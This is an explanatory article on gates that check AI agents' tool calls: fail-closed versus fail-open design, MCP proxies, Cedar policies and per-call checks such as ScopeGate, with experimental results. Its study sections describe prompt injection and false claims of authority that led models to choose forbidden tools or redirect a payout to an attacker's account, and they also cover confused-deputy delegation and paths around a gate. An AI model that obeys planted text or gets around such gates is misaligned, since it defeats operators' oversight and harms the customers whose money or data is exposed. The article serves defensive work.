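# Fail-closed gates and single entry points for AI systems: how they work, what they cost and how they fail

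## What a fail-closed gate is and how it can fail

In computer security, a gate is a checkpoint that allows or refuses a request before the request takes effect. File permissions and company firewalls are both gates. Gates have become a common safeguard for AI systems because of agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. These tools let a model that could otherwise only produce text send an email, delete a file or move money. Developers cannot foresee every action an agent will choose, so many of them send all its actions through one gate that refuses anything the rules don't allow. If there is no other path to the tools, the gate is a single entry point. A gate fails closed if it refuses requests when it breaks or cannot reach a decision, and fails open if it lets them through unchecked.

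For example, a shop might have a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent finds the order, and the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, to refund 38 euros. Before any money moves, an enforcement point, a piece of software between the agent and the payment system, holds the call and passes its details to a decision point. The decision point checks the shop's policy to determine whether the agent may issue refunds, whether the order belongs to the customer who is writing, and whether the amount is 50 euros or less. All three conditions are met, so the decision point approves the call, the enforcement point forwards it, and the payment system pays the refund.

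For a refund of 380 euros, the enforcement point would send back a refusal, and the agent could tell the customer that a member of staff has to review the claim. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents' inputs and outputs, requires the monitor to report every refusal, because an agent that receives no refusal may carry on as if the action had happened. In this example, it would promise the customer money that nobody has sent.

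Many tool calls now go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools. A proxy between the application and the tools is a convenient enforcement point.

If the shop wrote its refund rules into the model's instructions instead of using a gate, it would be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the model reads to change what the model does. The customer's complaint could contain such text. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agents' permissions, assumes that attackers can place instructions in documents, messages and tool results, and aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent deliberately proposes them. A gate of this kind only has to recognise a call that the policy forbids, not detect that somebody has fooled the model.

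### Default deny and failing closed

People often confuse default deny with failing closed. Default deny is a policy rule that refuses whatever no other rule explicitly allows, and it applies while the gate is working properly. If the shop gives its agent a new tool for changing delivery addresses and nobody writes a rule for it, default deny refuses every address change. Failing closed applies when the gate isn't working properly because its decision point has crashed or lost its network connection.

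Default deny makes more work for the policy author. *Tether* (2026), on a policy engine for monitoring agents, gives an example in Dogwood, a policy language that denies by default. The policy author wants to forbid uploads of a file copied from a list of servers. With only that prohibition, the agent could not upload anything or use its file tools, so the author must also add permits for those tools and for uploads to the approved address.

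The answers a decision point can return show the difference between default deny and failing closed. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft from the industry standards body OASIS, defines four: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that no rule covers the request, which is the case default deny is meant to handle. Indeterminate means that the decision point tried to evaluate the policy but could not finish, perhaps because some data was missing. A policy author can choose deny-unless-permit, which turns every answer other than Permit into Deny, or permit-unless-deny, which does the reverse. Neither setting helps if the decision point has crashed and returns nothing, so someone must separately set a rule for what the enforcement point does when it gets no answer.

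*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "protective defaults", which concern the configuration a system ships with, from "protective failure", which concerns what happens when part of it breaks. NIST's catalogue of security controls also applies them to different classes of system. The control for denying network traffic by default is in the moderate and high baselines, according to CSF Tools' copy of the text, *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*. Open Security Architecture's copy lists the control for failures of boundary devices in the high baseline only. An organisation that follows the moderate baseline must refuse unlisted traffic, but the second control does not require it to keep blocking traffic when its firewall breaks.

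All four combinations are possible. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a research prototype that carries out an agent's action only on a valid certificate and treats a certificate as revoked whenever it cannot reach the service that tracks revocations. At the other extreme is an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined this check in a study of agents' source code. The refund gate and the mail scanner in the table are invented examples.

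| | Refuses when it breaks (fails closed) | Allows when it breaks (fails open) |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses unlisted requests (default deny)** | The broker in *Sovereign Execution Broker*: no action without a certificate, and none while the revocation service is out of reach | A refund gate with a list of permitted calls, which forwards every call if the decision point takes longer than two seconds |
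| **Allows unlisted requests (default allow)** | A mail scanner that stops attachments on a list of known malware, and holds all mail while the scanner is down | Gemini CLI's optional check, in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*: it stops a call only on a readable reply from a model, and allows it if the reply is empty, garbled or missing |

The refund gate in the upper right is the easiest to misjudge, because someone who reads only its policy will see a strict list and miss the timeout setting that makes the gate weak.

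A gate can fail differently for different actions. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate for robots controlled by a language model. The gate rejects ordinary actions on any error, including a crash of its own policy checker. Because a robot arm that cannot get permission to stop is dangerous, a separate, narrow policy approves a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping motion or asking a human for help. Some systems also fail stale, meaning they keep using the last good configuration when they cannot read a new one. This remedy is relevant to the outages at the network company Cloudflare in November and December 2025.

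### Where the requirements come from

One set of requirements comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study considered the threat from a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write programs. Keeping outsiders off the machine does not stop such a user. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user may do. The list can be laid out as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells.

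Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. The study then applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system ran mostly with that check suspended, so the check was not always in force. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

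Designers of agent gates still use the three requirements as a checklist. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that is the only MCP proxy between a model's client and its tool server. It runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and its four layers of rules are deterministic, so engineers can test each one alone. Whether the proxy intercepts every call depends on how it is installed. If the agent can reach the tool server by another route, the gate will miss calls even if the proxy's code has no flaws.

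*Kairos* points out that a monitor at the level of tool calls sees only the actions an agent declares. A call to run a script, for example, reveals little about what the script will do. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore checks the system calls that a tool makes to the operating system while it runs, and can block one harmful step inside an otherwise harmless tool. It applies a preset policy to familiar cases and uses a language model to assess whether any other access is necessary and safe. This is a sensible way to handle unforeseen requests, but it makes Anderson's third requirement harder to meet, because no one knows how to test a language model completely. *Agenra* instead checks calls with a small core whose functions have machine-checked proofs.

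Anderson's model assumes hardware that works or tolerates faults, so it doesn't cover a monitor that breaks. This omission matters as much for a fail-closed gate as what the model does cover.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which most security courses still teach, appeared three years later. It lists eight design principles, two of which concern gates directly. One is fail-safe defaults, which means basing access on permission rather than exclusion. The paper credits the idea to E. Glaser, who also chaired the panel behind Anderson's study, and favors it because people are more likely to notice the mistakes it produces. If the shop forgets to permit a legitimate action, the gate refuses it and somebody complains the same day. With a list of prohibitions, a forgotten entry lets a forbidden action through, and people may never notice in normal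 use.

The name has probably added to the confusion, because "fail-safe" here refers to mistakes in design or implementation. The principle amounts to default deny and does not settle what an enforcement point should do during an outage. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit: outsiders can never enter through it, and insiders may use it only in an emergency. *SoK* (Ruohonen, 2024), a review of the literature on safe defaults, found that publications on them multiplied from the mid-2010s, partly because so many internet-connected devices were insecure.

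The second principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder extended it beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when engineers are most tempted to bypass a gate. They also distrusted saving time by reusing earlier verdicts, since permissions may have changed in the meantime. *AgentBouncer* knowingly accepts this risk by storing each of its model's verdicts and reusing them until the agent's run ends. This avoids a new query when a request is repeated, but it also repeats any wrong verdict.

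Least common mechanism, another of the eight principles, counts against a single entry point. It is the principle that designers should minimise any machinery that all users share and depend on, because a mistake in it harms everyone at once. Complete mediation favours one gate, so a designer cannot fully satisfy both principles. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

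The terms decision point and enforcement point reached many organisations through NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), a guide to networks that do not trust requests based on their location. It divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which opens or closes the connection to carry it out. These parts communicate over a control plane, the part of a system that sets and distributes policy, while requests travel over the data plane. Resources should be reachable only through an enforcement point. The guide compares the area behind that point to an airport's departure lounge, where everyone is trusted because they have all passed one checkpoint, and advises keeping the area as small as possible.

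NIST also listed seven threats to its own design. An administrator can make an unapproved or mistaken change to the policy engine's rules, and a compromised policy administrator can open connections that the policy forbids. An attack or a hosting provider's error can make the decision point unreachable, which may stop a whole enterprise from working. Someone who steals valid credentials can do whatever the account is allowed to do. Monitors cannot read encrypted traffic. An intruder can use stored logs and policies to find out which accounts are worth stealing. Dependence on one vendor's formats can make it very expensive to switch when that vendor has a security problem. Finally, software agents that help run the gate can mistake harmless actions for attacks, or the reverse, and an outsider might trick one, now usually through prompt injection, into doing something the outsider has no right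 to do.

For outages, NIST's remedy is to run copies of the gate in several places. It adds that this reduces the risk without eliminating it.

### What a gate costs in availability

A gate in series with a service adds its own failures to those of the service. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a model service is up 99.5% of the time, that the gate in front of it is up 99.9% of the time, and that the two fail independently. If the gate fails closed, a request can succeed only while both are up:

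0.995 × 0.999 = 0.994005, or 99.40%

Without the gate, users lose 0.5% of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month, or 216 minutes. With it they lose about 259, because the gate is down for about 43 minutes when the service is working.

If the gate fails open, users keep their service during those 43 minutes, but their requests run unchecked. At 100 tool calls a minute, that is about 4,300 unchecked calls a month. The choice also affects who bears the consequences. When the refund gate fails closed, customers with broken kettles wait while staff handle their claims by hand. When it fails open, the shop may pay refunds it doesn't owe and may not notice for weeks.

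Downtime adds up when a service sits behind several fail-closed gates in a row. Five gates, each up 99.9% of the time, would leave the same service unavailable for about 430 minutes a month, twice the original figure.

The assumption of independence makes little difference for the single gate. Users would lose 216 minutes if all its outages fell within the service's own, and 259 if none did. The assumption matters much more for backup copies. Two independent copies of the gate would both be down for one millionth of the time, which is less than three seconds a month. But NIST warns that redundant parts are vulnerable to common mode failure, in which a single event brings down identical elements in the same way. A faulty policy file sent to both copies would do this, and the second copy would then not reduce the shop's downtime.

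These averages also assume that nobody is trying to cause the outage. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes a gate that halts all agent actions if it loses contact for too long with the service that vouches for it. The paper concedes that an outsider who can keep that connection cut can halt every agent in the affected zone, and it recommends redundant connections and backup sites. If a gate fails open instead, an attacker who can knock out the decision point can choose when requests run unchecked. *Sovereign Execution Broker* gives that as its reason for failing closed, because otherwise an attacker could isolate the broker and use old, compromised certificates. The case for failing closed is strong where a wrong action is irreversible, as a payment often is, but much weaker for a tool that only looks up opening hours.

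### Wrong verdicts from a working gate

A gate that never goes down can still make wrong decisions. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Designers can usually lower one only by raising the other. *Kairos* attributes this trade-off to missing information. Whether an action is legitimate often depends on where some data came from and what the user intended, but the monitor can only estimate the data's origin and has no full description of the user's intent. If the monitor can only allow or block an action, it must err towards blocking legitimate work or allowing attacks. *Kairos* proposes also letting it hold an action's effects in a staging area and release them later if they pass.

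When attacks are rare, even a gate with low error rates can block far more harmless calls than harmful ones. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful, and the gate has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. It stops nine of the harmful calls and misses one, but it also blocks about 100 harmless calls, so roughly 11 in 12 refusals are mistakes. People who encounter a gate mainly through its mistakes look for ways to turn it off. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized the general problem in 1975, and their eighth principle says that a protection mechanism must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

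A gate can apply its rules correctly and still give a wrong verdict if its policy is incomplete or its data is wrong. *Agenra* concedes that its monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy, and that a compromised address directory can supply a wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. Proofs about the checking code do not prevent these errors, because the code is working as specified.

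A gate can fail in five ways:

1. It breaks, and its failure setting determines whether requests stop or run unchecked.
2. It judges wrongly, because a rule is missing or mistaken, because its information is false, or because the model that does the judging errs.
3. A path leads around it, so that some actions take effect without ever reaching the enforcement point.
4. An attacker takes it over, and gains control of the policy and of any keys that the gate holds.
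5. Its users switch it off, often because its delays and mistaken refusals are plain to them every day and the harm it prevents is not.

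## A proxy that decides which tools an agent may see and call

An agent that uses MCP first requests a list of tools from a server. The list gives each tool's name, description and input format, and the model chooses from it. A gate can shorten this list and can also refuse a call, but MCP requires neither. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that the protocol leaves an application to trust a server's tool list without verification, even if the list includes a tool for deleting every message in a mailbox.

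*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) describes a proxy that controls both which tools an agent can see and which it can call, and compares it with the simpler method of telling the model which tools it may use.

### How the proxy works

The proxy keeps a registry that tags every tool with one or more domains, such as payments or analytics. Each agent has a JSON Web Token, a signed statement of its identity and role. When an agent requests the tool list, the proxy verifies the token and looks up the role in a policy file to find which tags that role may use. It then returns only the tools with at least one of those tags. An analytics agent's list, for example, includes analytics tools but not the tool for issuing refunds. Security engineers call this attribute-based access control, because the rules refer to attributes of agents and tools instead of naming each one.

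When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the tags again before forwarding the call, because a model can invent a tool's name or pick one up from text that an attacker has planted.

Hiding a tool makes the model less likely to try it, but the proxy must also refuse the call to be sure of stopping the action. A product that only hides tools has a serious flaw, because an agent can still call them. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes this problem in an MCP server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Operators could restrict agents to read-only tools, but the server only removed the other tools from the list and still accepted calls to them. Version 3.6.0 fixed the flaw, which the database rates 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

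Refusing a call also gives the agent a message to pass on to the customer, as with the 380-euro refund, while hiding the tool does not. *Governing AI agents at the gateway with Cerbos and agentgateway* (Olivier, 2026), a post on the website of a company that sells policy software, describes a gate whose refusal messages can also include who could approve the request. It makes sense to hide tools that an agent may never use, and to show tools that it may use within limits but refuse calls that exceed those limits.

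### How well models police themselves

Uppala filled the registry with 507 tools for real services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool outside its domain. A quarter of the tasks name the forbidden operation, a quarter only imply it, a quarter include a claim of special authority, and the rest begin with a harmless step and go on to a forbidden one. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

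Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, they received all the tools from the permitted and forbidden domains, 71 to 182 at a time, with no guidance. In the second, they received the same tools and a prompt that listed the permitted ones by name and prohibited all others. In the third, the proxy filtered the list of tools. The unauthorized invocation rate is the share of tasks in which the model chose a tool from the forbidden domain.

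| Model | All tools, no guidance | All tools, prompt listing the permitted ones | List filtered by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The prompt helped Llama a lot and Qwen very little, although the two models are about the same size. On tasks that only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen chose a forbidden tool slightly more often with the prompt (58%) than without it (52%). Haiku was the most susceptible to claims of authority. On tasks that included such claims, it chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time without guidance and 22% with the prompt.

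The rates of 48% to 68% come from the runs without guidance, where nobody had told the models that any tool was off limits, although the paper's abstract says they occurred even when models had instructions not to use the tools. A model that picks the refund tool for a refund request in those runs is not disobeying an instruction. The second column, with rates from 4% to 37%, is the better measure of how poorly the models restrict their own tool use.

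Even those rates may overstate what happens in ordinary use, because the test forced the models to call a tool in every task. Uppala later let them choose whether to call one, and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Restrained only by the prompt, Haiku made no call in 99% of these cases, Llama in 13% and Qwen in 35%. The requests differed from those in the first test, but the result suggests that much of Haiku's 11.5% came from forcing it to call a tool. Uppala tried only one prompt template, and none of the three models is among the strongest available today.

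The 0% in the last column follows from the design, because the measure counts only choices from the forbidden domain and the proxy had removed that domain from the list. Any model would have scored zero on any set of tasks. The experiment therefore provides evidence against relying on prompts, but hardly any about how well the proxy would withstand an attack on itself.

The zero also doesn't measure what an agent does when the tool it needs is missing. Given the filtered list and the 100 impossible requests, Llama made no call in 29% of cases and called a permitted tool that could not do the job in the other 71%. Those calls might also cause harm. Qwen made no call in 86% of cases.

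Uppala also tried 140 legitimate requests. The proxy refused no permitted calls, but Qwen's success rate still fell from 59.3% with the unfiltered list to 48.6%. Llama's rose from 73.6% to 82.1%, and Haiku's stayed below 20% in every condition. Uppala attributes the differences to the change in which tools the models could see.

The proxy adds little delay. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to answer a request for the tool list, most of it spent querying the database, and 99% of requests took less than 4.5 milliseconds. A model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond. But Uppala measured the delay on a single machine, and only for listing tools, not for the second check on calls. Naming the permitted tools in the prompt, with a registry of 500, would add about 25,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to every request.

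### What the proxy has to trust

The proxy relies on whoever issues the tokens. Someone who obtains the signing key can give any agent any role, and both of the proxy's checks will then approve calls that they should refuse.

The proxy also relies on the registry's tags being correct. If an attacker or a hurried employee tags a refund tool as analytics, every analytics agent can use it. Since one matching tag is enough to grant access, adding a second tag to a tool can only widen access. The proxy doesn't check whether a tool's behavior matches its description.

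Uppala's third assumption is that no agent can hand work to another agent with wider permissions. The proxy must also be the only route to the tools, so Olivier's set-up runs the agent in a sandbox and blocks its other outbound connections.

### Amazon's gateway and the Cedar language

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells the same kind of gate as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. The gate left its trial phase on 3 March 2026 and was available in thirteen regions, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) reports that since June the gate's rules can also use filters for harmful content and sensitive information.

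Administrators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. Each rule either permits or forbids certain requests. If any forbid rule matches a request, the gateway refuses it, even if a permit rule also matches. The order of the rules doesn't matter. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, the gateway allows the request. If no rule matches, the gateway refuses the request, which is called default deny.

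AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has an example that lets only a user called John issue refunds, up to a limit. The policy below combines that rule with a ban adapted from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, which stops refunds on orders more than 90 days old. In Cedar, the principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool, the resource is the gateway, and the context includes the call's inputs.

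```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource
) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now
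};
```

Suppose that John's agent makes four requests:

| Request | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $120 on a 10-day-old order | Matches | Does not match | Allow |
| Refund $120 on a 120-day-old order | Matches | Matches | Deny, because forbid overrides permit |
| Change a delivery address | Does not match | Does not match | Deny by default |
| Refund $500 on a 10-day-old order | Does not match | Does not match | Deny by default |

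The last refusal comes from an error in the documentation. AWS states the requirement as "$500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below 500. Because the error is in a permit rule, it only blocks a legitimate refund of exactly $500.

An error in a forbid rule can be more dangerous. If a call arrives without an order date, Cedar cannot evaluate the 90-day condition. According to its documentation, Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, so only the permit rule would apply and the refund would go through. Cedar's designers considered refusing every request when a rule produces an error, but worried that a faulty 101st rule could then stop an application that had worked with 100. They instead let each application inspect the reported errors and override the decision. AgentCore reduces the risk by checking new rules against the tools' declared inputs. A policy author can also put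 the date condition in the permit rule, because a permit rule that produces an error grants nothing.

AgentCore hides tools as well as refusing calls. It leaves a tool off the list if the policy would refuse every call that user could make to it, so a colleague of John's would not see the refund tool. John would see it because some of his refunds are allowed, and the gateway would then check each call separately. MCP servers can also offer documents and ready-made prompts, and AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* says the gateway always lets agents list and read those. A company's tool policy therefore does not protect a confidential file published in this way.

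AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how administrators can test rules without enforcing them, either individually or as a whole set. When a single rule is in log-only mode, the gateway records what that rule would have done and continues to enforce the others. It also counts the requests for which the rule would have changed the decision, so an administrator can see how much current traffic the rule would block before switching it on. When the whole set is in log-only mode, the gateway enforces no rules, even those marked as active. An administrator who confuses the two settings could turn off all enforcement while intending to test one rule.

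### The cost of each new tool

Under default deny, someone has to approve every new tool before any agent can use it, and new tools are arriving quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

Tagging tools by domain reduces the number of access decisions. Suppose a company has ten kinds of agent and 507 tools, as many as in Uppala's registry. Setting access separately for each kind of agent and each tool would take 5,070 decisions, and every new tool would add ten. If the company sorts the tools into seven domains, it needs 507 tags and at most 70 decisions about which agents may use which domains, and a new tool needs only a tag. But every agent with access to that domain can then use the new tool, so if a tool that looks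 up a receipt and one that cancels all of a customer's payments have the same tag, any agent that can use the first can also use the second.

Hiding tools also weakens one of Saltzer and Schroeder's arguments for default deny, that people soon notice a missing permission. A refused call appears in the logs, but an agent may never try to call a hidden tool, which leaves no record that it needed the tool. The person who asked for the work may conclude that the agent can't do it.

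A setup error can also make the gate refuse every call. The AgentCore gateway needs three permissions to consult the policy, and AWS's command-line tool for creating gateways doesn't grant them. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* warns that without them the gateway refuses even calls that the rules permit. It adds that one of the missing permissions can go unnoticed in log-only mode until the administrator turns on enforcement, so users can lose all their tools on the first day of enforcement after a trial that appeared to succeed.

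### What happens after the first call

A gateway can check the call an agent makes, but not always what follows from it. For example, a support agent may not be allowed to issue refunds but may be allowed to send requests to a finance agent that can. If it requests a refund, the gateway approves the message and the finance agent pays. The finance agent is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this failure depends on the second agent treating the request as a legitimate instruction, and that it isn't specific to AI.

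Systems behind an MCP server typically receive the server's identity and not the agent's, so they often can't identify who started a request. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 6,137 MCP servers and found that 2,846 (46.4%) either did not check authorization or reused an earlier approval for later calls.

A single agent can also do harm through a series of individually permitted calls, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing it to an outsider. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gate that tracks what an agent has done in a session and blocks prohibited combinations. Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the results would not depend on whether the attack fooled the model. On AgentDojo, a common test of attacks on agents, the gate reduced the success rate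 of data theft to 0%, from 75% to 100% depending on the domain. It also reduced the agents' success rate at their proper tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. The gate's guarantee covers only combinations that someone has thought to prohibit.

AgentCore now has rules of this kind, written in Dogwood, the extension of Cedar that *Tether* also uses. A hospital could use them to stop an agent from messaging outside systems once it has opened a patient's record. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AgentCore checks the rules only against events in the same session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A limit of three transfers therefore starts again with each new session. AgentCore can carry the original caller's identity from one agent to the next, but only within a single AWS account and region, according to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity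 propagation*.

The usual reply to the objection is that downstream services need their own checks. Surapani and colleagues observe that a gate close to the model has the most information about the task but is easier to bypass, while one close to the resource is hard to bypass but may receive only a valid credential. They recommend several layers, with the last check made by the service that carries out the action. In the refund policy above, the model supplies the order date in the call and might be mistaken or influenced by an attacker, so the payment system should look up the date in its own records.

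*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested downstream checks in a simulated medical claim that passed from a client to a patient's agent, then to a hospital's agent, and finally to an insurer's agent. Each receiving agent verified the sender, and later agents also verified the original authorization. Any failed check stopped the request. The system rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering. It missed an added permission to approve reimbursements because the component under test checked the order of the participants but not whether any of them passed on more authority than it had received.

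A second experiment exposed a larger weakness. All the agents that created or verified authorizations shared one secret key, so a dishonest hospital agent could raise the claim's limit from 120 to 9,000 euros and still produce valid evidence. The remedy is evidence that only the originator can create and an intermediary cannot rewrite. The full set of checks took a median of about 5 milliseconds, excluding network time, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It will probably be harder to get agents, gateways and services from different organisations to agree on how to represent delegated authority.

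## Rules that check the contents of each tool call

An agent with permission to issue refunds can still refund too much or send the money to a stranger's account. The proxy that Uppala tested would forward both calls, because it checks only the agent's role and the tool's tags. Checking the input format doesn't help either, since an attacker's account number has the same format as a customer's. A rule has to check the values themselves, as Amazon's example policy does when it limits refund amounts.

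*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes "capability gating", which is choosing which tools an agent has, from "per-call authorization", which is deciding whether to allow a particular call given its values. Many developers get only capability gating unless they add per-call authorization themselves.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three common toolkits for building agents to find out what happens after a model produces a tool call and before the tool runs.

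LangChain and its companion LangGraph look up the requested tool by name, usually check the format of the inputs, and run the tool. Developers can attach callbacks, but these are for observing calls and don't reliably block them. LlamaIndex checks that the requested tool exists and runs it with whatever values the model supplied. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents work with payments, restricts an agent to a fixed list of actions and to the permissions of the developer's Stripe key. Within those limits, it forwards the model's choice of amount, currency and customer.

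Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call these vulnerabilities, because the toolkits leave authorization to the developer. The audit covers only public code, so Stripe's servers may make further checks. The danger is that a developer assumes the toolkit has already checked authorization. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain acted on a predetermined model output and changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's.

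In a companion test, the attacker's text presented the unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials, and 15 flagship models did so in 19%.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is a gate called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools and makes four checks:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Any value that the policy restricts, such as a payout account, must be on an approved list.
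3. An amount of money must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. A call that changes something must, where the policy requires it, come with an idempotency key, a unique label that stops a repeated request from paying twice.

ScopeGate allows a call that passes every check and refuses all others, including any that cause an error inside the gate. The operator writes the lists and ceilings, and model output must not influence them, because the planted text that changes the account in the call could then also change the list of approved accounts. When Mellafe Zuvic sent the payout call through ScopeGate, the gate refused it because the attacker's account was not on the list.

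Mellafe Zuvic then wrote 48 hostile calls, with misspelled tool names, invisible characters, wrong data types and strange amounts. ScopeGate allowed none of them. A language model acting as the attacker was given the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized attempts in 40 rounds, and ScopeGate blocked all of them. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test.

A test suite written by a gate's own author shows that the gate handles the cases the author thought of. Here, the tests exposed a real flaw. An early version refused any amount greater than the ceiling, but computers have a special value, "not a number", that is never greater than, less than or equal to any number, so the gate let a call with that value through. The current version requires the amount to be within the range, so it refuses "not a number".

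The gate's score of 0 out of 48 thus came after its author had used the same suite to repair it. The tests can't detect a failure on a kind of input that nobody considered, or a wrong entry in the operator's list. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to measure how often the gate wrongly refuses. Even if they were a random sample of real traffic, zero refusals would be consistent with a wrongful refusal rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

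### A gate as a function

ScopeGate compares a call with fixed lists and limits, but many rules depend on records. Whether a customer may cancel a flight, for example, depends on the fare and the time of booking. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, therefore define a gate as a function with three inputs:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The function is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. It calls no model and can read the database but not change it. When the function rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

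Reddy and colleagues tested such gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers and must follow a written policy. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a ticket that isn't eligible for cancellation, the tool reports success. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

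They wrote four gates and compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. A block counts as wrong if the reference solution makes the same call.

| Gate | What it blocks | Calls blocked | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | Cancellations that break the rules on fare, timing, insurance or flights already flown | 161 | 0 |
| Read before write | Changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the session | 90 | 20 |
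| Baggage allowance | Wrong charges for bags, and removal of bags | 42 | 40 |
| Passenger count | Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over five attempts at each of 50 tasks. The gain was almost the same in a second experiment with 15 attempts per task, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment. Both models are now much less capable than the best models.

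The paper reports that GPT-4o mini triggered at least one rejection in 83 of 250 attempts, and GPT-5.2 in 43 of 250. The reference solution also avoids 242 of the 302 blocked calls in the table. The paper doesn't give an overall rate of policy violations with and without the gates.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the gain. This is plausible because it blocked the most calls and was never wrong, but its exact share is uncertain. When they started with five candidate gates and removed one at a time, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate by only 2 points. If that gate were responsible for a 12-point gain, removing it should have lowered the rate by much more. Removing any of the others raised the success rate by 3 to 6 points. It is much clearer that the baggage gate needed rewriting, since it was wrong 40 times out of 42.

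In one task, a customer lies about the time of booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate looks up the booking time in the database instead of relying on the customer's claim. Agents with the gates solved this task in 16 of 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. But blocking a wrong action doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the right one. On another task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly got the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

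Gates add little where the tools already enforce the policy. In τ²-bench's retail shop, the tools reject many forbidden calls. Adding gates there changed the number of successes on eight tasks from 40 in 64 attempts to 37.

### Failing open to avoid wrongful blocks

If one of these gates raises an error while it runs, the test software records the error and lets the call through. Reddy and colleagues chose this fail-open design so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate calls. This is reasonable in a simulation, where wrongly cancelling a flight does not affect real passengers.

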